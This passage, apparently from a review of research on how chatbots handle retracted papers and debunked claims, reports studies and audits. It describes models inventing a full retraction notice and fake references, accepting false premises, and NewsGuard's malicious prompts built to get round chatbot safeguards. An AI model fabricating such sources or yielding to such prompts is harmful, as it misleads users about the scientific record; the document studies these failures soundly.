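The study also mistakenly included two further papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. They scored 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o mini therefore responded to a retraction when the prompt contained one, but not when it had to recall it. The study can't show that the model had no record of the retractions, because nobody asked it about them. As with correction suppression, a model may have information that it doesn't use in a routine task.

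The follow-up study tested more directly whether the model could recognise debunked claims. Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers in the set, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true.

| GPT-4o mini's answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers (%) |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8 |
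| Consistent with research | 9.5 |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0 |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0 |
| Not true or not established | 14.6 |
| Not supported by research | 7.0 |
| False | 1.1 |

About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable. The model affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although its only fossil is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. Its answers were more cautious on prominent health questions. For five claims, all ten answers expressed doubt or disagreement, and three of those claims concerned COVID-19.

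Not every favourable answer is a mistake. As Thelwall and colleagues explain, a retracted claim has an unknown status unless other research has shown it to be true or false, and many of these claims were too specialised to check. They also did not test claims from sound papers for comparison. The retractions made no difference to GPT-4o mini's answers if it answers yes to two-thirds of all plausible scientific statements, but they made some difference if it answers yes to nine in ten.

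### Asking directly

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models directly whether papers had been retracted. He ran the models without web access, so they could not look up the answers. He used the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before any model's cutoff. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the papers as retracted (18 per cent), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16 per cent), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12 per cent).

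The models mostly recognised the same papers. All three flagged 14 of the 161 papers. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number would have been 161 × (29/161) × (25/161) × (19/161), or about 0.5.

| Models that called the paper retracted | Papers | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |
| Two | 9 | 9.3 |
| One | 13 | 52.9 |
| None | 125 | 98.3 |

Thelwall concludes that the answers reflect something the models learned from overlapping training text. That is probably right, and the most likely source is heavy press coverage of a few scandals. But the models might also share a tendency to flag papers on certain topics. One paper they were able to flag reported superconductivity near room temperature, and a physicist who had never heard of the retraction might have guessed from the abstract that the paper had been retracted.

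Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, the reason it gave was usually wrong or very general. Gemma attributed the retraction of the superconductivity paper to problems with reproducibility and fabricated data. According to the notice in Nature, the paper misrepresented where the materials came from, how the researchers made the measurements and how they processed the data. Models also often named the wrong journal.

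The wording of the prompt may have lowered the scores. It told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often explained a negative answer by saying that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Those answers followed the instruction literally, so they don't show whether the models could have recalled the retraction. The prompt also left out the authors and the journal, which most people would use to refer to a notorious paper. Thelwall himself suggests that models may store information about a retraction in a form that a title and abstract seldom bring up. The models may therefore have learned about more retractions than the scores of 12 to 18 per cent suggest.

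He also gave the models 34,070 papers from eight journals published by MDPI, a large open-access publisher, to see how often they would call a sound paper retracted. They raised 28 false alarms and gave 48,803 correct answers when they had only the title and abstract, compared with 55 and 48,977 when they had the full text. The false alarms could be convincing. In one, the model invented a complete retraction notice, including an editor's signature and a list of earlier papers that the authors had supposedly copied.

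These mistakes do not seem to come from spotting real flaws. When Thelwall asked the same models whether papers contained "clear errors", they said yes for between 58 and nearly 100 per cent of them, depending on the model and the journal. (Classifiers trained to predict retraction from a paper's text attempt a different task, which a later section covers.)

### Chatbots that flag too little or too much

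Most people use commercial chatbots, which can often search the web. Reis, Fago and colleagues (2025), in *INFORMAÇÕES ERRADAS, ACUSAÇÕES FALSAS, LINGUAGEM AMBÍGUA*, describe a test of 21 chatbots led by the Brazilian researcher Konradin Metze. The researchers posed as an author who feared that some references in an old list had since been retracted, and asked which ones. The list had 132 entries:

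- 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with one of the longest records of retractions in science
- 50 papers by Boldt that no journal had retracted
- 32 sound papers by other people called J. Boldt

On average, the chatbots identified 42.7 per cent of the retracted papers, ranging from none to 94 per cent. They also wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of Boldt's other papers and 4.5 per cent of those by his namesakes. At these rates, the average chatbot would have flagged about 32 papers, 10 of them wrongly.

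Chatbots that caught more retracted papers also flagged more of Boldt's sound ones, with a correlation of 0.83. Much of the difference between chatbots may therefore lie in how readily they call a paper by Boldt retracted, and much less in how well they distinguish his retracted papers from his sound ones. They flagged Boldt's papers four times as often as his namesakes'. If they had only been guessing more freely because the user expected some retractions, the two rates should have been the same, so Boldt's reputation or field of research was probably serving as a cue.

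The researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, with the original prompt and a shorter one, and got different answers. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots now put some papers in a new category, such as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. The hedging would be useful if the papers in that category were retracted more often than the rest, but the reported averages don't show whether they were.

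In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots with 93 retracted papers on stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" without mentioning the retraction.

| Chatbot | Answers using a retracted paper | Answers mentioning the retraction | Answers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
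| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

GPT-4o did far better here than GPT-4o mini did when grading papers. It is a larger model, and it was apparently searching the web, since some of its answers contained links. Asking a model for a particular study also encourages it to give details about that study. DeepSeek's zero means something different from a zero in Thelwall's study, because DeepSeek almost never found the paper and so had nothing to flag.

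Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 sound papers from the same journals and years, and no chatbot called any of them retracted. This comparison is good but small. A chatbot that wrongly flagged one sound paper in ten would still make no mistakes on 20 papers about 12 per cent of the time.

### Research tools

Tools built for searching the scientific literature might be expected to do better. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) compared six general chatbots with three research tools, using the free version of each between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers, including Wakefield's, and five that journals had retracted shortly before 23 May 2025. For each paper, they asked five questions in order:

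1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the topic.
3. Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
4. Is the paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

Every question was asked twice. An answer counted as wrong if it included a retracted paper without stating that it was retracted. Vague wording such as "controversial" also counted as wrong.

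| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

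The last three are the research tools. The figures are rough because there were only 15 papers. A 95 per cent interval for ChatGPT 5's score runs from about 30 to 75 per cent. But the gap between general and research tools is large enough to take seriously. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools rely on fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update with retractions.

The scoring also makes some results hard to interpret. A tool that failed to find the paper still got credit on the first two questions. The researchers later added sound papers and found that the tools could locate a given article up to 90 per cent of the time, but they used newer versions of the tools and asked only the first two questions. The study therefore has no false-alarm rate. The fifth question also presupposes a retraction, and the researchers didn't ask it about sound papers, so the study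 can't show how often a tool would invent a reason for a retraction that never happened.

The change in Consensus's results supports the explanation about databases. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five of the same papers. Its maker could fix this by changing the database, but removing a retracted claim from a trained model is harder, and a later section covers the attempts.

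*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by Tay, a librarian in Singapore, reports a similar dependence on records in a small test with two retracted papers. Tay chose one paper whose retraction had drawn much comment and one whose retraction had drawn almost none. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the first, apparently because other articles discussed the retraction, and missed the second. Undermind, another research tool, flagged the second and missed the first. Only its record for the second paper had the word "RETRACTED" in the title.

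Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies with much more capable ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. But chatbots can still recommend retracted papers. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink that had been retracted in April 2017. For a question about the immune system, it offered as the "one authoritative citation" a paper retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. These two examples were picked to make a point, so they do not show how often current chatbots make such mistakes. However, both retractions were more than two years old, and a search would have found them.

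### What a flag is worth

Retracted papers are rare, so even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. At Daily Baltic's figure of about two retractions per 1,000 papers a year, a set of 100,000 papers would include 200 retracted ones. GPT OSS had a hit rate of 18 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.057 per cent, or 28 in 48,831 (the 28 false alarms plus the 48,803 correct answers). At those rates, it would flag about 36 papers in the set correctly and about 57 wrongly.

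| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Not retracted | 57 | 99,743 | 99,800 |

Only 36 of the 93 flags would be correct, or 39 per cent. In general, if π is the share of papers that are retracted, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

A flag still raises the probability that a paper has been retracted from 0.2 per cent, the rate in the whole collection, to 39 per cent. The absence of a flag barely changes that probability, because 164 of the 99,907 papers that the model passes are retracted, which is 0.16 per cent.

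When a model labels a paper as retracted, it makes more sense to look the paper up on the journal's website, which takes a minute, than to ignore the label. On these figures, about two in five such labels would be right. Thelwall writes that it seems safe to ignore the wrong ones, but a user cannot tell in advance which those are.

The example rests on several assumptions. The hit rate comes from one model, but the false-alarm rate pools all three. In the full-text runs, GPT OSS produced 40 of the 55 false alarms and Gemma the other 15. The pooled rate also leaves out many unusable answers. Three models and 34,070 papers should have given about 102,000 answers, more than twice the number that Thelwall could count. The hit rate is based on famous retractions and would probably be lower for obscure ones. The share of retracted papers also varies. *Do links to retracted papers predict future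 retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.5 million biomedical papers, of which journals later retracted 4,323, or about 41 in 100,000.

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The second row uses 40 in 34,070, the lowest false-alarm rate that GPT OSS could have had in the full-text runs. The hit rate of 5 per cent and the figure of 5,000 retracted papers are only illustrative.

| Assumption changed | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct (%) |
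|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 57 | 39 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.12 per cent | 36 | 117 | 24 |
| Hit rate of 5 per cent | 10 | 57 | 15 |
| 41 papers retracted | 7 | 57 | 11 |
| 5,000 papers retracted | 900 | 54 | 94 |

The last row could describe a field where a large share of papers come from paper mills. Nearly every flag there would be correct, but the model would still miss 4,100 retracted papers.

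### Designing a sound test

Every test needs sound papers, and the choice of those papers can greatly change the result. Thelwall's models wrongly flagged 0.06 per cent of ordinary papers, while Metze's chatbots wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of the sound papers by a notorious author. The systems and prompts also differed, but a test with only ordinary papers could not have revealed that chatbots use an author's reputation as a shortcut. Each retracted paper should therefore be paired with a sound one that resembles it as closely as possible. *Retractions Revisited* (2026), a study of the language of fraudulent papers, shows that this is practical. It pairs 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 sound ones from the same journal and year, and 98 per cent of the pairs also match on topic. Matching on author and public attention as well would help in tests of whether systems recognise retracted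 papers.

A test also needs a large random set of papers to estimate how many false alarms would occur in practice, because close matches are not a fair sample of what users ask about. If a model flags none of n sound papers, the 95 per cent upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 sound papers with no false alarms.

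For closed-book tests, the papers must have been retracted well before the model's training cutoff. Thelwall's margin of nine months is sensible, because news of a retraction takes time to spread and some training text is already old when developers use it. Including some papers retracted after the cutoff would also be useful. A closed-book model cannot have learned of those retractions, so if it flags these papers as often as those retracted earlier, it must be relying on the topic, the authors or earlier criticism.

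Testers should use the same papers for closed-book and search-connected runs, and report the results separately. A search-connected system can fail because it never finds the paper, its database lacks the retraction notice, or it finds the notice but doesn't tell the user. These failures have different fixes, so testers need to record what the system retrieved as well as what it answered.

The answers need separate marks for truth, status and reason, since a system can be right about one and wrong about another.

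| Paper | Is the main claim true? | Status | Reason for retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefield's paper on MMR | No | Retracted in 2010 | False statements about how the children were referred and about ethics approval |
| The forged cheetah fossil | No | Retracted in 2012 | The fossil was a forgery |
| A sound result published twice | Yes | Retracted | Duplicate publication |
| A sound paper | Yes | Not retracted | None, so any reason given is invented |

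Tests of unprompted behaviour need a further distinction, because a historian may cite a retracted paper quite properly. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that do scientific work:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, all papers cited as support).

A system that cites 20 papers in support of its claims, without warning that one of them has been retracted, scores 0.95. Discussing a retraction as history does not lower the score. But a system that cites no papers scores 1, so the score should be paired with a measure of whether the answer is useful. Most answers will also score close to 1 because retracted papers are rare, so the paper recommends the score mainly for contested or fraud-prone topics.

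Finally, testers should ask each question several times and in several wordings. At least one version should name the authors and the journal and leave out any instruction to judge from the abstract. Repetition shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't add papers to the sample. The uncertainty in a hit rate should therefore reflect the number of papers, which is only 217 for Thelwall and colleagues' 6,510 reports. GPT OSS's hit rate of 29 out of 161 has a 95 per cent interval of about 13 to 25 per cent, and asking about the same 161 papers a hundred more times would hardly narrow it.

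## What chatbots do when they can search the web

A chatbot with web access can find a refutation published this morning, but it can find a new false claim just as easily. How it handles a debunked claim therefore depends on which pages it fetches and how it uses them, as well as on what it learned in training.

### From question to answer

Products differ in detail, but a search-connected answer usually takes five steps:

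1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine ranks the pages that match.
3. The system fetches text from pages near the top of the ranking.
4. The model weighs what the pages assert against each other and against what it learned in training.
5. It writes an answer, often with links.

A chatbot can miss a refutation at any of these steps. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives the example of a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia shelled in June 2026. Pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and a reader who believed them might ask a chatbot why Ukraine bombed the monastery. In the first hours after the attack, there may be no refutation to find. Later, a search query that uses the reader's words may match the false reports better than the accurate ones.

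Copying can also push a refutation out of reach. Suppose that ten pages match a query, two of them fact-checks and eight of them repeating the claim, and that the chatbot reads five. If the ranking had nothing to do with accuracy, the chance of reading neither fact-check would be

C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56 / 252 = 22 per cent,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pages from n. If 30 more sites then copy the claim, the chance rises to C(38, 5) / C(40, 5), or 76 per cent, although both fact-checks are still online.

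Real search engines favour well-known sites, which makes copying less effective. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chat assistants relied heavily on fact-checking sites and mostly cited highly credible sources. But on the war in Ukraine, they also cited around 130 disinformation sources, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

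Sometimes the refutation is on a different page from the claim, as when a journal publishes a retraction notice separately from the paper. It may also be in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found debunkings that existed only in Turkish and summarised them for him.

Other refutations are on sites that AI companies cannot read. KFF's *CDC Vaccine Panel Ends Universal Hepatitis B Recommendation* (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 websites, in which 60 per cent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler (a program that collects web pages for an AI company), compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites.

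Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured where search-connected answers go wrong. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about same-day BBC reports. The chatbots chose the right option 88.1 per cent of the time. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

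| Cause of the error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Found too little relevant material, or none | 38.8 |
| Found a related page with different details | 32.7 |
| Gave an answer in a form that the program could not score | 9.2 |
| Overrode the fetched evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2 |
| Misread the evidence in some other way | 11.1 |

The first two causes, both failures to find the right page, account for 71.5 per cent of the errors. One question in Hindi was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report put it at 7 per cent, but chatbots used English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent. Blocking by news sites had a limited effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC, yet it answered 90.4 per cent of the questions correctly, presumably because other sites carried the same facts.

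The chatbots were 89 to 97 per cent accurate with search and 51 to 61 per cent accurate without it. But models that answered 88 to 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 per cent right when Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64 per cent of the time. The chatbot that noticed the most false premises (80 per cent) ranked second in accuracy. The most accurate one noticed 59 per cent, but was better at finding the right page.

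These questions were about details of true news stories, and few people had any reason to publish a false version. When a claim has been debunked, some of the relevant pages assert it, so a chatbot can find a relevant page and still answer wrongly. Mistakes in weighing the evidence probably make up a larger share of errors on debunked claims than on these questions.

### When nobody has written the refutation

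A data void is a topic on which credible sources have published little, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) used the idea in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* to challenge a widely cited report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33 per cent of answers. It suggested that the network was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or find.

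Alyukov and colleagues gave four chatbots the same 13 prompts, submitting each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's highly specific prompts, and 20 were responses to prompts that the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced no citations of Pravda sites. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites when there is little else to find.

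That explanation is convincing, but it does not rule out manipulation. A propaganda network can create a void by inventing a story so specific that nobody else has written about it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes false stories that President Zelensky of Ukraine had used stolen aid to buy a particular hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. Several chatbots repeated such stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. There were also only 13 prompts, so a few more obscure ones could have changed the figure of 5 per cent considerably.

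A chatbot can misreport the status of a false claim even when it does not endorse the claim. Thirty of the 34 answers with a Pravda link did not use it to support the claim, but a third of those 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Those answers would lead a user to think that a fabricated claim was contested.

Publishing a refutation seems to help chatbots reject a false claim. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations, collecting 2,268 answers. The models rejected 93 per cent of the fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76 per cent of the others. They repeated a fabrication outright in 3 per cent of answers, and another 16 per cent would have left the user unable to tell whether the claim was true.

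The models also repeated vocabulary from the published corrections when these had appeared in time for training, which suggests that at least part of the effect comes from training rather than search. But fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already spreading widely, so other coverage of those claims may explain some of the difference.

However, chatbots can still give misinformation about a claim after a refutation has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after it had published articles about them.

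Giving a model the refutation works better than leaving the model to search for it. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that web search moderately improved OpenAI's models, while Google's rarely found relevant sources. Accuracy rose greatly when researchers supplied summaries of articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A summary of a fact-check on the same claim nearly gives away the answer, so this result mainly confirms that the models can use a refutation once they have it.

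### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a disease called bixonimania to show her students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and darkened eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens.

The team published the first of two blog posts about the made-up disease in March 2024. Two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) followed on 26 April and 6 May. Osmanovic Thunström described the signs of fakery in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper stated that it was entirely made up.

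Chatbots soon described bixonimania as a real disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, then suggested bixonimania after she mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

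Three researchers at an Indian medical institute also missed the signs and cited the preprints as legitimate sources in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. On 7 April, Nature published a news report on the experiment, and several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. The preprint server has since taken down both preprints.

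Until shortly before the Nature report, bixonimania was a fabricated claim but not a debunked one, because nobody had publicly refuted it. Asking chatbots about it during that time tested whether they would notice that their source was absurd. If a chatbot fetched the paper containing a statement that it was made up, it read a refutation and ignored it. After the report, the same question tested whether a chatbot could recognise a debunked claim, but the test was easy because hardly anyone had written about bixonimania except the hoaxers and the people exposing them.

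Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models, but the dates suggest that search produced at least some of the first answers. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post and 13 days before the first preprint. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so one available in April was very unlikely to have been trained on a post from March.

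Copilot might also have had no source. If a user asks about a disease by name, a model may answer as if it exists, and calling an unfamiliar disease "relatively rare" requires no information about it. Gemini's remark about blue light is harder to explain this way.

By 2025, the answers could have come from either training or search. The corrections are equally hard to trace, because a chatbot could have found the Nature report by searching, or its developers could have retrained it or added a rule about this one word. Asking each chatbot the same questions with and without search, as recommended earlier for retracted papers, would help to separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to count how often the failure happens, because the quoted answers show only that it did.

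### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard has regularly audited leading chatbots since 2024. For each audit it chooses ten false claims that are spreading online and writes three prompts about each. Euronews (2025) describes the prompts as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 18 per cent of answers in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. Two audits from the summer of 2025 fill in part of the path between them. NewsGuard (2025) gives the June figures, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July. (For August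 of both years, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Refuted the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

False answers nearly doubled over the year, but refutations also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in a press release that a broader failure rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49 to 35 per cent. The rate of false answers matters more if the concern is that chatbots may mislead users, because a refusal leaves users no worse informed than they were.

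Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes developers made during the year, training chatbots to answer more prompts and giving them access to the web. Search can raise the rate of false answers by supplying the false claim. A model without search has no information about a story invented last week and may respond that it has none, while a model with search finds several detailed accounts it can repeat.

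The audits cannot separate the effect of search from the effect of chatbots answering prompts they used to decline. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent. Search may have caused that rise. But chatbots may also have been declining the hardest prompts in 2024, and answering those would have raised the rate even if search did no harm. If their answers to the other 69 prompts in every hundred had stayed the same, they would have got 17 of the 31 newly answered prompts wrong.

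The sample of claims is also small. Between July and August 2025, the rate of false answers rose by 15 points, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the whole year. The chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so much of the change probably reflects which ten claims NewsGuard picked. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over ten claims would then have a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points, and the difference between two audits would have a standard error of about 9 points. The rise over the year would be a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

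The malicious prompts also make the failure rate harder to interpret. A chatbot that gave in to all of them but refuted the claim in response to every other prompt would have a failure rate of 33 per cent, even though it had recognised every false claim when asked honestly. The rate therefore partly measures obedience, as with the models told to argue for conspiracy theories.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells data to AI developers. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* tested two of the company's own products as a remedy. One restricts a chatbot to publishers that NewsGuard considers trustworthy, and the other supplies NewsGuard's debunkings of current false claims. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent checks of the audits, though it does not make them wrong. Alyukov and colleagues complained that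 NewsGuard's March 2025 report left out the full set of prompts and the scoring rules, and that it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

Fewer figures are available for 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots. That is lower than in August 2025, but within the range of monthly variation.

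### Chatbots compared with search engines

A test by NPR and NewsGuard in mid-July 2026 produced more favourable headlines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers from both organisations wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard then put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and NPR scored the answers. An answer counted as a debunking only if it did all of the following:

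- challenged the claim directly at the start
- analysed the premise or its sources accurately somewhere in the text
- reached the right conclusion

On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise of the question about the monastery. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

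NPR's result is closer to those of NewsGuard's audits than the headlines suggest. Chatbots debunked 75 per cent of claims in the July 2025 audit and 65 per cent in August 2025. Those audits included malicious prompts, which NPR's test did not. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures. Its test is not fully independent of NewsGuard, which supplied the narratives and the fact-checks NPR used for scoring.

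NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures, where nothing challenged the false narrative. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed this way less often than search engines. The standard was generous to search engines, since one good link was enough to pass even if most users would never open it.

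The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. They debunked the narratives more often than not, but they failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most narratives, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Google objected that the questions didn't reflect normal use and that many "failed" answers gave helpful context and links.

A chatbot can find reasons to doubt a claim and still mislead. When Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such story, and the claim came from a video that impersonated it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

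Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a narrative than in answers that succeeded. The sites may have contributed to these failures, or Claude may have found few other sources on those narratives.

An answer that links to sources can still be unreliable. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries had no support in the cited sources. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, which in his experience usually produces a better answer.

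### When an authority changes its mind

The false claims discussed so far came from propagandists, hoaxers or people who were mistaken, and official sources mostly contradicted them. On 19 November 2025, however, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The CDC had begun the old page by stating that studies had shown no link and, in large type, that "Vaccines do not cause autism", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). In the new version, it claimed that studies cannot rule out a link, which KFF, a health policy organisation, describes as misleading. Former CDC leaders and current officials said that the agency's career staff had not been involved.

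Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* reports that the website's new wording echoed ideas promoted by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. KFF counts dozens of studies, covering hundreds of thousands of children, that found no link between vaccines and autism. The CDC now treated the claim as unsettled, although it remained refuted in the scientific record.

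The phrase "cannot rule out" is likely to mislead a chatbot, because it is true of almost any refuted causal claim. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than a certain size, and larger studies lower that limit. A chatbot that treats the phrase as evidence for a link is making a mistake, because the phrase would be equally true if there were no link.

Models that have learned to trust certain sources could make this worse. In the worked example of training on vaccine passages, a health agency's style perfectly predicted that the writer would reject the claim. Search engines that rely on an agency's reputation may now rank the rewritten page near the top, and models that rely on it may treat the page as accurate. The BBC test counted overriding the fetched evidence with prior beliefs as a cause of error, but here a chatbot that did so would be right about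 the vaccine.

A chatbot that can answer "Do vaccines cause autism?" without the CDC's web page would still need the page to answer "What is the CDC's position on vaccines and autism?" A model with a training cutoff in mid-2025 and no web search would probably get the first question right and the second wrong, since it could only report the old position. A model that searched the web and trusted the page completely would get the second right and the first wrong.

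The available tests suggest that models' views on vaccines and autism are hard to change. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) presented models with claims that contradicted their views, and varied the levels of authority and evidence behind each claim, in 16 combinations. On settled subjects such as vaccines and autism, GPT-4o mostly kept its position, shifting mildly only when both authority and evidence were high. The CDC's page has the authority, and a reader could easily mistake its discussion of studies for the evidence. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths, including when the user firmly believed them. All three models came out before the CDC changed its page.

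The US government now has its own chatbot, America.gov. Gounder asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

None of these tests compared the same chatbot's answers before and after 19 November 2025, so they cannot show whether the new page changed what chatbots tell parents. Researchers could find out by giving a model an archived copy of the old page in some runs and the new page in others, while keeping the other search results the same. They should ask about both the vaccine and the CDC's position, because a chatbot that ignored the new page would get a perfect score if asked only about the vaccine.

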